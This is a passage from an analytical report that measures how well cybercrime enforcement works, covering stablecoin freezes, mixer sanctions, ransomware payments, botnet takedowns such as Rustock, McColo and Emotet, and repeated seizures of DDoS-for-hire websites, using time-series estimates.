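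Many owners also move their money before it can be frozen. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied freezes on the Ethereum blockchain up to August 2025. At least 7 percent of the USDT addresses and 19 percent of the USDC addresses were already empty when the freeze took effect. Last-minute transfers were rare, and far more money left days or weeks earlier. Among the destinations the researchers could identify, regulated exchanges received the most. This suggests that exchanges are worth watching, but most of the money went to addresses they could not link to any known service.

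Waiting for the police is one reason a freeze may come late. Tether says in ICIJ's *Cryptocurrency giant Tether is wildly profitable* that it coordinates freezes with law enforcement and does not act on analytics firms' labels alone, and it argues that freezing too early can harm an investigation. In November 2026 Tether, the TRON blockchain and Chainalysis announced a task force that would freeze criminal funds without waiting for reports. The task force has no verified results yet, according to the Korean news article *테더·트론·체이널리시스, 신고 기다리지 않고 트론 USDT 범죄자금 선제 동결한다* (채, 2026).

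Sanctions greatly reduced the use of at least one service that no company could shut down. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a program that pools many users' deposits so that observers can't easily match them to withdrawals. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) found that transactions fell by more than 90 percent within a month on all three blockchains it examined. They recovered little or not at all after the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. A mixer hides each user among the others, so it becomes less useful to those who remain as people leave. Anyone can copy the program, but a new copy has no pool of users to hide among. The study left out copies and did not establish where former users went, so it can't show how much laundering moved elsewhere.

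Laundering as a whole has continued to grow. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports Chainalysis' estimate that it passed $82 billion in 2025. Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of that through nearly 1,800 wallets, up from a handful a few years earlier. Like the payment companies that screened out test buyers, these networks sell help with evading enforcement, and some plan for freezes.

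The evidence of a payment chokepoint for ransomware is weak. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* found that attackers still mostly used bitcoin, which stablecoin issuers can't block. The reported 8 percent fall in payments in 2025 seems to come from comparing the first estimate for 2025 with the revised estimate for 2024. Payments hardly changed if first estimates are compared with each other, or revised ones with each other. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives the first estimates as $813 million for 2024 and $820 million for 2025. Chainalysis later raised the 2024 figure to $892 million and expects the 2025 figure to reach $900 million.

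Chainalysis found that the share of victims who paid fell steeply, from about 63 percent in 2024 to under 29 percent in 2025, while the number of claimed attacks rose by half. The security company Sophos found no such fall in its survey, *State of Ransomware 2026*. Among victims whose data was encrypted, 48 percent paid, close to the four-year average. The two figures cover different groups, and attackers may claim victims whose files they never encrypted. Chainalysis's explanations, as summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*, include better incident response, more scrutiny from regulators and international action against the operators. Better incident response gives victims less reason to pay, but it doesn't stop those who decide to pay from buying bitcoin.

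## Botnet takedowns measured before and after

A takedown is a coordinated action that removes or seizes the servers, domain names or accounts an abusive operation needs. It can do lasting damage even though servers and domain names, unlike merchant accounts, are cheap to replace. An operator who loses every command server at once also loses contact with the infected devices and has to infect new ones. Some botnets never recovered from this, while others were back within weeks, and researchers have only partly explained the difference.

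### The steps of a takedown

Investigators first map the botnet by studying its malware to learn which servers it contacts and where it will look if those disappear. Before Microsoft acted against the spam botnet Rustock in March 2011, the security company FireEye had recorded the location and lifetime of each command server. Krebs on Security (2011) calculated from these records that the average server had lasted 251 days. More than 100 were running when Microsoft acted, all but two of them in the United States. One hosting company had 16 on its network and said it had never heard of Rustock, although Spamhaus and the Shadowserver Foundation both said they had sent it several reports.

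The next step is to get legal authority without warning the operator. Microsoft sued Rustock's unknown operators in a federal court. It needed to seize the servers themselves, because the malware contained their numerical addresses and could reach them without domain names. Its lawyers used a trademark law that lets a company seize counterfeit goods first and attend a hearing a few days later. They argued that the law applied because Rustock's emails misused the trademarks of Microsoft and the drug maker Pfizer, and the judge agreed. Mark Rasch, a former prosecutor, objected that a server, unlike a counterfeit handbag, may hold data unrelated to the case.

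A botnet's command servers all have to be cut off at once, because an operator with one working server can use it to send the infected devices to a new address. Microsoft's *Taking Down Botnets* (2011) describes how its staff and US marshals seized Rustock's servers from five hosting companies in seven cities while upstream network providers cut off the servers' IP addresses. Dutch police dealt with servers abroad. A court also gave Microsoft more than 1,500 domain names that Rustock could have used as a fallback, and the company bought others before the operators could. Newer botnets can have several unrelated fallbacks. TechRadar's *Adversaries are no longer just targeting products* reports that Glassworm, which stole software developers' passwords, received commands through rented servers, a blockchain, a file-sharing network and Google Calendar. In May 2026 CrowdStrike, Google and Shadowserver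 cut all four channels at the same time.

All this leaves the malware on the victims' computers. That was a serious problem with Coreflood, a botnet that stole banking passwords, because the program kept recording what people typed even when no server answered. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet* describes what American officials tried in April 2011. They filed a civil complaint against 13 unnamed defendants and obtained warrants for the servers and 29 domain names. They also obtained a temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue before hearing the other side. It allowed the government to run a substitute server that answered infected computers in the United States with a command to stop the malware, though owners could opt out.

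The command worked because Coreflood was old. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) explains that, unlike many newer botnets, it did not check who had sent an order. The command stopped the program only temporarily. Officials could have deleted the program, but they were wary of changing strangers' computers. The head of the organisation running the substitute servers described the approach to Krebs on Security as "baby steps".

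Infected computers contacted the substitute server about 800,000 times on 13 April and fewer than 100,000 times on 22 April, according to eWeek's *Microsoft, FBI Reprogram Botnet to Remove Coreflood Permanently*. Because a computer made contact every time it restarted, these figures don't show how many computers were infected. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size* nevertheless reported that the botnet had shrunk by nearly 90 percent in the United States. The department said this happened because Coreflood could no longer update itself to evade antivirus programs, and because the FBI and internet providers had told many victims about the infection. One hospital network had found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers.

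By June the decline had levelled off. Krebs on Security (2011) reported that the FBI had sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to the computers of 24 victims, all of whom had agreed in writing. The FBI then asked to switch off the substitute server, which took a lot of staff time to monitor. Coreflood would start running again on the remaining machines, but its operators no longer had its domain names, so they could not collect what it stole.

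Courts have since allowed malware to be removed without asking each computer's owner. In August 2023 the FBI deleted the Qakbot malware from victims' computers under a court order, according to Shadowserver's *News & Insights*. Such an order covers only the malware it names, but computers infected with Rustock often carried 16 to 20 other malicious programs. Deleting one program also does not fix the weakness that let it in.

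### McColo

The most famous takedown was that of McColo, a hosting company with servers in San Jose, California, though Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* places the people who controlled it in Moscow. Its customers ran the command servers of six major botnets, as well as fake pharmacies and sites with images of child sexual abuse. Years of complaints to the company had achieved nothing. In November 2008 the Washington Post showed the results of an investigation to Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, the two networks that connected McColo to the internet. Both cut it off on 11 November. No court took part, unlike in the shutdown of another host, 3FN, the following year.

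Spam fell worldwide as soon as McColo lost its internet connection. Four days later, McColo found a reseller that connected it to the network of Telia, a European company. Telia cut the connection within hours, but the infected computers had already begun sending spam again.

Many of the command servers had moved to McColo from Atrivo, an American host that had lost its connections weeks earlier. When McColo was disconnected too, some moved on to Russia. Spam began to rise two weeks after the disconnection. Martin (2009), in *Spam levels recover*, cites Google data showing that average weekly spam in the second half of March 2009 was the same as before McColo was disconnected. Google's researchers suspected that spammers had adapted, either by building sturdier botnets that sent less or by running existing ones below capacity to attract less attention.

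Four months of reduced spam is still useful. Suppose spam fell by 60 percent, stayed there for two weeks, and then rose steadily to its old level over the next 16 weeks. The disconnection would have prevented about as much spam as the world normally received in six weeks, and it required only that two networks drop one customer.

The measured drop in spam depended on where it was measured. Spamhaus recorded a drop of about 60 percent in attempts to deliver spam, and early reports put the drop at two-thirds, but published figures ranged from 5 to 90 percent. Most email providers refuse messages from addresses on a blocklist before they examine the content. Blocklists were particularly good at catching botnet spam, so a provider that counted only what got past them missed much of the decline.

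A takedown can reduce the spam sent to a provider much more than the spam that gets past its blocklist. In an invented example, a provider receives 1,000 spam messages a day, 800 from botnets and 200 from other senders. Its blocklist stops 95 percent of the botnet spam and 20 percent of the rest, so 40 botnet messages and 160 others get through. A takedown then eliminates 600 of the botnet messages, leaving 200, of which 10 get through. Total spam falls by 60 percent, from 1,000 messages to 400, but the spam that gets past the blocklist falls by only 15 percent, from 200 to 170.

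Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, looked for this effect at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. After McColo was disconnected, total spam fell sharply and varied much less from day to day. For some customers, the provider rejected mail to addresses that did not exist. That check stopped as many as 900,000 messages on some days before the disconnection and about 50,000 afterwards. Blocklist rejections also fell by more than spam as a whole. But the early checks together removed between 32 and 56 percent of spam before the disconnection and about 43 percent after it, so the amount of spam reaching the later content filters also fell considerably. A customer whose filters had already caught most botnet spam would have noticed less change than the headlines suggested.

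### Separating a takedown from everything else

The effect of the McColo takedown was too sudden and too large to be a coincidence. Most takedowns are followed by smaller changes, which are hard to attribute to the takedown without a control group.

In February 2010, Microsoft took 276 domain names from the Waledac botnet. *What do my stats say on Waledac's takedown?* (2010), by a Microsoft analyst, counted the addresses from which Waledac sent mail to the company's business customers and found little difference before and after. But mail from another botnet, Rustock, had dropped almost to zero the day after the takedown. This looked like evidence of a hidden link between the two botnets until the analyst found a fault in his script that had disrupted the figures for every botnet that day.

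Botnets also disappear without enforcement. eWeek's *Botnet Takedowns* lists two, Harnig and Swizzor, that seem to have shut down on their own around the beginning of 2011. If the police had raided either one a week earlier, the raid would have looked like a complete success. Infections decline anyway as people replace their computers. Thirteen months after the Waledac operation, the number of infected addresses had fallen from between 70,000 and 80,000 to about 22,000, and Microsoft itself attributed the drop partly to "natural decay".

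The most systematic attempt to deal with these problems comes from Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data*. They used ten years of messages to a spam trap, an internet domain whose addresses nobody had ever used for real mail. It collected 127 billion messages, which they matched to 260 internet providers in 60 countries. For each provider and week they calculated

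W = A / C,

where A is the number of addresses sending spam and C the number of customers. They called W "wickedness". Their model predicts each week's W mainly from the previous week's, along with factors such as national income and the provider's position in the network. A takedown shows up as a departure from that prediction. For every week from the takedown to six weeks later, the model estimates a coefficient b, and the cumulative change is

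e^(b₀ + b₁ + … + b₆) − 1.

For McColo, the first coefficient is about −0.191, which corresponds to a fall of 17.4 percent. Over the whole period, the coefficients add up to about 0.369, which corresponds to a rise of 44.6 percent.

Of the 12 takedowns studied, six reduced W in the first week, but only three showed a reduction after six weeks: Bredolab by 17.2 percent, Rustock by 13.9 percent and Waledac by 3.5 percent. W increased after the other nine, with the largest increase, 113.8 percent, following the Virut takedown in 2013. W could increase because operators who lose their infected computers infect others. Spamhaus had predicted this after the McColo takedown, since the old malware would keep looking for servers at McColo's addresses. The changes also differed between regions. Six weeks after the Grum takedown in 2012, South America had fewer spam sources in proportion to its customers,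 while most of the rest of the world had more.

The exact percentages may be unreliable. In Google's data, spam volume stayed below its old level for four months after the McColo shutdown, but the model puts W well above the expected level after six weeks. W counts senders rather than messages, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, because Edwards and colleagues say counting messages gave essentially the same results. Their single spam trap may have received mail from an unrepresentative group of spammers. The model also can't separate the effects of takedowns that happened within six weeks of each other. The Coreflood operation came four weeks after Rustock, and the combined estimate for the two is a rise of 13.8 percent, which makes Rustock's apparent success less certain.

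Still, spam sources declined over the long run, and the takedowns don't seem to be the main reason. In the model, the first lasting change comes in December 2010, which Edwards and colleagues connect with better filtering, and the second in June 2012, after Visa had tightened its rules for high-risk merchants. The second change is weak evidence that payment enforcement reduced spam itself, a question the test-purchase studies left open. It is weak because the researchers used the model to pick the dates and then looked for events that fitted them.

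### Five botnets compared

| Botnet | Reported size | Method | Arrests at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waledac, February 2010 | 70,000 to 80,000 addresses | Civil suit, 276 domain names | None | Its operator built another botnet |
| Rustock, March 2011 | About 1 million computers | Civil suit, servers seized | None | It did not return |
| Emotet, January 2021 | About 1.6 million computers | Police took over the servers and later deleted the malware | Two | It returned after ten months |
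| Qakbot, August 2023 | 700,000 infections over four years | The FBI took over the servers and deleted the malware | None | A new campaign began within four months |
| Lumma, May 2025 | 394,000 computers in two months | Civil suit and warrants, about 2,300 domain names | None | It was close to its old level within about two months |

The sizes of the two botnets are hard to compare because Waledac's is a count of addresses at one time, while Qakbot's comes from its operators' database, which covers July 2019 to August 2023. The operators may have controlled far fewer than 700,000 machines on the day the FBI acted.

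Rustock almost stopped sending spam on the afternoon of 16 March 2011. Months later, eWeek's *Rustock Botnet Size Nearly Halved Since Server Takedown* reported Microsoft's estimate that fewer than half of the infections remained, and the botnet was still not sending spam. The price of new infections can't fully explain why it didn't resume. At the prices Levchenko and colleagues found, a million compromised computers would have cost between $5,000 and $200,000, which a botnet capable of sending 30 billion emails a day could probably have earned back. The operators may have feared what investigators would find on the seized drives. They may also have seen less point in rebuilding. Spamit, a large pharmacy affiliate program, had closed the previous autumn, and sellers would soon have trouble with their banks.

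Waledac also stayed down after its 2010 takedown, but its operator, Peter Levashov, who had earlier run the Storm botnet, went on to run Kelihos. New versions of Kelihos appeared after takedowns in 2011 and 2012. It had at least 50,000 infected computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, when Spanish police arrested Levashov in Barcelona in April 2017. He pleaded guilty the following year. Counting only Waledac infections would make the 2010 operation look like a lasting success, but it interrupted Levashov's spam without ending it.

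Emotet recovered differently, with help from another botnet. It spread through email attachments, and its operators sold access to the infected computers to other criminals. Police from eight countries took over its servers in January 2021 and used them in April to delete the malware from victims' machines. That November, the gang behind the TrickBot botnet started installing a new version of Emotet on computers it already controlled, so Emotet's operators didn't have to start from nothing. They also had customers ready to buy access.

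Lumma could return even faster because it hardly needed to keep control of infected machines. It is an infostealer, a program that copies passwords and other data from a computer and sends them to whoever rents the software. After that, the criminal loses little if contact with the computer is cut off. The takedown removed domain names and control panels, which are cheap to replace, and left the developers and their customers free to infect new victims.

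Whether these five botnets returned was more closely related to what the operator had to rebuild, and how profitable rebuilding was, than to size or arrests. Size and arrests don't distinguish the botnets that returned from those that didn't. For example, Emotet came back after police arrested two people, and Rustock disappeared without any arrests. With only five cases, the pattern may not hold for other botnets.

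### How operators respond

*Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) examines the weeks after a takedown more closely. It follows three operations that delivered malware, using records of downloads on 12 million computers with Symantec's security software, sampled one day a week from October 2015 to September 2016.

While the authorities were redirecting traffic from Dridex, a botnet that stole banking details, to sinkholes in late 2015, its operators used more servers than before, in as many as 35 countries. They also began delivering other criminals' malware. Ife and colleagues compare this with what criminologists call defiance, an increase in offending in response to enforcement. Dridex's activity later declined, but the data do not show why.

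Upatre, a program that installed other malware, became much less active after Russian police arrested the people behind Dyre, the banking malware it mostly delivered. A few months later it was spreading again, through a smaller group of servers with computer-generated domain names instead of the large email services it had relied on. In the third operation, Dorkbot's activity dipped only briefly after police seized servers and redirected its domains. Its operators had been moving from one main server to another before the takedown, and they continued afterward.

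Ife and colleagues had few details about what the police had seized, so they could not tie any change to a particular step. They also warn of survivorship bias, because botnets that attract a takedown may differ from those that don't. A large, well-organised operation is a more likely target and perhaps more likely to recover. Publicity probably biases the record in the opposite direction. Agencies and security companies announce successful takedowns, usually on the day, and have little reason to publicise those that failed or were abandoned. The companies often supply the measurements too, as Microsoft did for Rustock, and they sell protection against the same threats.

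### Repeated operations since 2024

Police forces have responded to the return of botnets by planning repeated takedowns. Operation Endgame, which Europol coordinates, began in May 2024 by targeting several kinds of malware that ransomware gangs used to get into company networks. It has since carried out more rounds, sometimes against the same targets. Qakbot was targeted again in 2025.

The latest round, in November 2026, involved nine countries and three kinds of malware. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) gives totals of 235 servers and 257 domain names. About half of the servers belonged to CastleRAT, which lets an attacker control a computer remotely. Gootloader, which spread through fake legal documents on hacked websites, accounted for 14 servers and 218 domain names, and police cleaned 681 websites it had infected.

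The U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) reports at least 25,000 Gootloader infections since 2018, which would make it a small botnet compared with Rustock. But gangs used it in ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims, who lost about $28.8 million, or roughly $650,000 each. The operation was probably worth its cost if it prevented even a few such attacks, but it is too early to know whether it did.

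The third target, the infostealer StealC, is the clearest test of repeated enforcement. Police had already seized its servers in June. Politie's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026), a statement by the Dutch police, reports that officers have watched for new StealC servers ever since and that 102 have gone offline, 80 of them through Dutch action. That is about five a week. The same approach made PayPal accounts short-lived for DDoS-for-hire services. But criminals kept setting up new StealC servers for at least 20 weeks. The police have not published figures on how much StealC stole before and after June, so outsiders cannot tell whether the takedowns have reduced theft or only made the criminals pay for more servers.

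A single operation sinkholed Sality in August 2026. Its effect may well last, but it came very late. *International Operation Disrupts Sality P2P Botnet* (Muncaster, 2026) cites Europol's estimate that the botnet once had more than a million machines. By the time of the takedown it had a little over 15,000, a drop of more than 98 percent from its peak. CrowdStrike estimates that the operator stole at least $150,000 in cryptocurrency through the program Sality had mainly installed over the past eight years. That minimum averages less than $20,000 a year. The operator had other sources of income, and officials have not named anyone. News reports also gave a figure of 11 million infected devices, but Europol had counted internet addresses, and one device can use many of those over 23 years.

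### When rivals take over the devices

Devices stayed infected with the Conficker and Mozi malware long after the operators lost control of them, and Vu and colleagues note that many routers were still compromised two years after the authorities disrupted the VPNFilter botnet. If such a device still has a weak password or vulnerable software, another botnet can take it over, and the takedown makes this easier by removing a competitor.

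In August 2025, American authorities took control of RapperBot, a botnet of tens of thousands of devices such as video recorders and routers, and charged its alleged operator. Aisuru, a more powerful rival botnet that had appeared in late 2024, then took over some of the freed devices. Aisuru was already carrying out attacks of record size and infecting new devices quickly, so it is unclear how much the extra devices strengthened it.

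In October 2025 the operators of the Aisuru botnet used it to start another, Kimwolf, which could also infect devices behind a home network's own protection. Krebs on Security reports that Aisuru had issued more than 200,000 attack commands and Kimwolf more than 25,000 by the time of the March 2026 operation against them and two other botnets. Akamai, which helped with the operation, estimated that Aisuru and Kimwolf had between one and four million devices. With a range that wide, a before-and-after comparison could miss a large change in the botnets' size.

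Acting against all four at once had an advantage over the RapperBot operation because the largest competitors could not divide up one another's devices. But smaller botnets that had copied Kimwolf's way of spreading can still infect the same video recorders and streaming boxes until an owner or manufacturer fixes the devices, and many cheap ones never receive an update.

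## Seizures of DDoS-for-hire websites

DDoS-for-hire services, or booters, sell attacks that are easier to count than the devices in a botnet. A booter charges a few dollars for a basic subscription, or around $20 for a month of unlimited use. Most attacks last five to ten minutes and are too weak to bring down a major website, but they can cut off a home connection or an unprotected server. Customers use them to disconnect opponents from online games, and some teenagers have used them to disrupt school exams.

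Police have repeatedly seized booters' domain names since 2018, and academics helped with the largest operation. As a result, these seizures are probably the best-measured enforcement campaign against any kind of online abuse.

### Counting attacks and visitors

Many booters rely on reflection. The booter sends small requests to badly configured machines and forges the return address, so the machines send much larger replies to the victim. The requests use UDP, a protocol that doesn't check who sent them. Researchers run decoys that look like such machines and record the victim's address when a booter tries to use one.

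Vu and colleagues used four sources of data. Two were networks of decoys, called Hopscotch and AmpPot. The third was alerts from customers of NETSCOUT, which sells protection against DDoS attacks. These alerts include attacks that don't use reflection but may miss short, weak ones. The fourth was the running totals of attacks that about three-quarters of booters display to impress customers. The researchers visited 207 booters every Monday to record these totals.

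Booters have an obvious reason to exaggerate their totals. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) looked for signs of invented numbers and found only a few, such as a counter that had started at 150,000 instead of zero. The weekly figures of the largest booters varied the way real counts do, and they dropped at the same times as the decoy data.

The police also redirected visitors from the seized sites to a warning page that the researchers hosted. By the end of July 2023, the page had logged 1.8 million visits, not counting bots.

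There was no control group, because a seizure affects a booter's customers everywhere at once. Both studies instead use interrupted time-series analysis. The researchers estimate the long-term trend and the usual seasonal ups and downs, then calculate how many attacks each week would have had if the pattern had continued. If they expected 50,000 attacks and counted 35,000, the estimated effect is a 30 percent cut. In simplified form, the model is

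ln(expected attacks in week t) = a + ct + s + bI,

where a is the starting level, c the growth per week, s an adjustment for the month, and I equals 1 in the weeks when the seizure might have had an effect and 0 otherwise. The change is e^b − 1, as in the spam model.

With this method, the estimated effect of the seizure includes the effect of anything else unusual that happened in those weeks. The researchers also chose the length of the period partly by testing which length fitted the data best, so a drop may look more certain than it is.

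### The seizures of December 2022 and May 2023

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domain names belonging to 48 DDoS-for-hire websites, or booters, which took about half of all working booters offline. Twenty-five of the 48 came back, after a median of 19 hours. On 5 May 2023 the authorities seized 13 more domain names belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a name in December. All 11 returned, after a median of 42 hours. The nine repeat targets had become quick at setting up replacements, with a median of one hour between registering a new name and having a working site.

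The sites that returned had 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than before, even though most had changed only the ending of their address. The replacement formula would have predicted little damage, because a domain name costs little. Operators could replace the name within hours, but they could not replace the audience that knew the old one. Booters announced their new addresses on the messaging service Telegram, where customers who didn't follow the right channel would miss them. A major directory of booters had also closed voluntarily after the first seizures.

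The number of attacks fell much less. Vu and colleagues summarise the drop after the first wave as 20 to 40 percent. Converting their model's coefficients into percentages gives a wider spread:

| Source | Attacks per week, before and after | Estimated change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | −62% to −3% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | −63% to −13% |
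| NETSCOUT, UDP attacks | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | −26% to −4% |
| NETSCOUT, TCP attacks | 300,000 to 240,000 | −1% | −8% to +6% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | −20% to −5% |

The sources cover such different parts of the problem that only the changes are comparable. The estimated changes are smaller than the raw drops because the model accounts for trend and season. The estimated change was close to zero for attacks using TCP, a protocol less typical of booters, which supports the view that the seizures caused the fall in other attacks.

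The effect lasted six weeks at most, and in February 2023 the Hopscotch count rose above its earlier level. Two large booters, which carried out more than half of all attacks by their own count, survived both waves. New, smaller booters replaced most of those that had disappeared.

Even this may overstate what the police achieved, because attacks often dip around Christmas. No booters were seized in December 2021, yet the same model gives a drop of 37 percent in the Hopscotch data and 18 percent in NETSCOUT's UDP attacks, about the same as the drops a year later. The other two sources show no clear drop in 2021, so the seizures probably had some effect. Vu and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound.

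The second wave had no statistically significant effect in any source. The decoy data are too noisy to rule out an effect, with an estimated fall of 33 percent in AmpPot and an estimated rise of 27 percent in Hopscotch. But the estimated change was close to zero in the two steadier sources, NETSCOUT and the booters' own totals.

### Earlier seizures and a forum closure

The FBI had tried a similar operation on 19 December 2018, when it seized 15 domain names and announced three arrests. Collier and colleagues estimate that reflection attacks were 32 percent below the expected level for ten weeks. Vu and colleagues estimate that attacks recovered in about six weeks. Kopp and colleagues found a smaller reduction, possibly because their study covered only four months and ignored seasonal patterns. Attacks on American targets fell by 49 percent and on British ones by 27 percent, but attacks on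 French targets did not change measurably, perhaps because French speakers had their own booters.

Two of the three largest booters closed, leaving the third with about 60 percent of the market. Collier and colleagues expected this concentration to make the next seizure especially disruptive. By 2022 the market was concentrated again, this time in two booters, but neither wave of seizures stopped them.

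The longest drop in attacks followed a decision by the owner of Hack Forums, then the main English-language forum for such services. In October 2016, after a phone call with an FBI agent, he removed the forum's booter section and banned booter adverts. Attacks stayed 30 percent below the expected level for 13 weeks. Israeli police had arrested the alleged operators of vDOS, a leading booter, the month before, which may explain part of the drop. Even so, the forum's owner, who had a commercial reputation to protect, may have reduced attacks more than a court order against 15 domain names did.

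Seizing a single large booter had less effect. After police took down Webstresser, then the biggest, in April 2018, attacks fell by 21 percent for three weeks. But attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, presumably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

Collier and colleagues first looked for periods when attacks fell below the model's prediction, then matched those periods to known events. With this method, a drop that happened by chance can be wrongly attributed to an event. The method provides better evidence about the events that matched no drop, which included several arrests and sentences. The researchers concluded that publicity about court cases had no consistent effect.

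### Warning people who search for a booter

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts warning young people that DDoS attacks are illegal. The adverts appeared when someone in Britain searched for booters. Vu and colleagues report that the campaign cost a few thousand pounds.

Attacks on British and American targets had both been rising. Collier and colleagues indexed attacks on each country to 100 in June 2016 and compared the slopes of the trends. In 2017 the slope was 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. During the advertising campaign it rose to 6.8 for the United States and fell to −0.1 for Britain. Attacks on British targets jumped in August, two months after the campaign ended, and then began growing again.

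The United States serves as a rough control group, which the studies of seizures lack, but the comparison can't rule out other causes specific to Britain. A British court sentenced a 19-year-old for offences connected with vDOS on 19 December 2017, just before the adverts began, and the Webstresser arrests the following April included people in Britain. Police in other European countries later ran similar adverts, with mixed short-term results.

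If the adverts worked, they probably did so by deterring new customers. Many users wrongly believed that hiring a booter was legal, and the adverts could warn people who were still looking for one. Collier and colleagues infer that the growth in attacks came from new customers, because the growth stopped without any sign that existing customers had quit.

### What a temporary reduction is worth

The share of a year's attacks that a temporary cut prevents is

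size of the cut × weeks it lasts / 52.

A 30 percent cut that lasts six weeks prevents about 3.5 percent of a year's attacks (0.30 × 6 / 52). If the cut starts at 30 percent and shrinks steadily to zero over those weeks, it prevents half as many, about 1.7 percent. Even on Collier and colleagues' more favourable estimate, the 2018 seizures prevented only about 6 percent of a year's attacks.

It is hard to say whether that is worth the expense. Suppose, for illustration, that a wave of seizures costs $1 million. A 43 percent cut from the 80,000 attacks a week that AmpPot counted would prevent about 206,000 attacks in six weeks, at nearly $5 each. A 13 percent cut in the totals that booters reported themselves would prevent about 43 million, at roughly two cents each. The harm per attack also varies widely, from an interrupted game to a cancelled exam.

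Good timing can make a seizure more valuable even if it reduces attacks only briefly. Police usually act just before Christmas, when they expect more gaming and more attacks. The evidence that attacks peak at Christmas is mixed, but each attack may do more harm when families are at home and online.

Repeated seizures could, in theory, extend the effect. Keeping attacks 30 percent lower all year would take almost nine waves of seizures, each as effective as the first. The May 2023 wave suggests that later waves would be less effective.

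Deterring new users might prevent more attacks than either. Suppose booters carry out 100,000 attacks a week and the number would otherwise grow by 1,000 each week, close to the global growth rate in Collier and colleagues' model. Stopping that growth for 26 weeks would prevent 351,000 attacks, compared with about 180,000 for a 30 percent cut lasting six weeks. The benefit would continue after the campaign if the people it deterred never signed up. Britain's jump in August suggests that many of them signed up later, or that others took their place.

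### Fake booters and the case for more waves

The case for repeated waves of seizures is that they reduce trust in booters even when the sites return. *Taking Down Booters*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post by the researchers behind the 2025 study, argues for making the market feel permanently unstable. By the post's standard, enforcement would succeed if teenagers stopped using booters casually and only a few committed criminals still used them.

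The NCA tried to speed this up by setting up convincing fake booters before the December 2022 seizures, expecting that customers who had lost their usual service would find them. The sites warned anyone who registered instead of launching attacks, and officers visited a few registrants in person. The fake sites received about 7,000 visits in two months. At their peak on 30 December, they had a third as many visits as the seized and returning booters combined, but interest faded after about a week. The NCA revealed the operation in March 2023 so that customers would wonder whether every other booter was fake too.

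The seizures apparently frightened some users and operators. Members of Hack Forums warned one another about police traps, and far fewer claimed that booters were legal than five years earlier. Weekly messages in the seized booters' Telegram channels fell from about 1,000 to 300 over two months. One operator who wanted to leave the business called it risky and expected more police action. Most customers also seem inexperienced enough to be frightened off, since only about 2 percent of visits to the warning page came through a public proxy, which hides the visitor's address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor.

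The main evidence against this strategy is that the number of attacks recovered while visits to the returning booters stayed low. The people who lost trust may therefore not have been the ones ordering most of the attacks. Others went elsewhere, and a quarter of the internet addresses that reached the warning page had tried more than one seized booter. The forum discussions are also weaker evidence than they look, because Hack Forums no longer seems to supply many of the customers.

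Vu and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure of the second wave. Seizures may drive out only operators who weren't very committed, in which case later waves will achieve little. Or it may take many more waves to wear down the rest. Two waves are too few to tell which is right.

### Operation PowerOFF since 2024

Police have since made more seizures and arrests under the name Operation PowerOFF. In December 2024 they seized 27 booters, arrested three operators and identified 300 users for further action. The U.S. Justice Department's *Law Enforcement Seizes 9 DDoS-for-Hire Webpages as Part of Global Crackdown* describes the next round, in May 2025, when Polish police arrested four administrators. Several of them had run sites that American authorities had already seized, so losing a website had not stopped them from operating.

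By April 2026, U.S. authorities had seized more than 100 domain names in four years, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown*. That month's operation focused more on customers. The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* reports that Europol had obtained details of more than three million user accounts from seized databases. Europol now describes a "prevention phase" that includes search adverts aimed at young people and the removal of more than 100 web addresses from search results.

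In September 2026, American authorities seized NightmareStresser, one of the most durable booters, which had already lost a domain name in 2022 (Greig, 2026, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*). The site advertised itself as the longest-running service of its kind, and security experts said it had more than 550,000 users.

There seems to be no study of these later waves comparable to the work on 2018 and 2022, and the security companies' figures can't replace one. DigiCert's *2025 DDoS Biannual Report* attributes an 84 percent fall in attacks in the first half of 2025 partly to police operations. But the company had also changed its alert thresholds to filter out minor events, which alone would lower the count. NETSCOUT's *DDoS Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted just over eight million attacks in the second half of 2025, about as many as in the first. It also describes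 a booter with a built-in chatbot that chooses the method of attack, which could make it easier for beginners to start.

The figures for 2026 are just as hard to reconcile. The security company Link11 found 42 percent fewer attacks on European organisations in the first half of the year (Woollacott, 2026, *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control*). But more than half of that period came before the April operation, and the most powerful attacks grew stronger. In the third quarter, Cloudflare recorded a 215 percent rise in DNS amplification, a form of reflection that booters commonly sell (The Hacker News, 2026, *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%*). Any reduction in such attacks from the April operation had probably ended by then, at least among the networks that Cloudflare protects.

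## What statistics show about anti-spam and computer misuse laws

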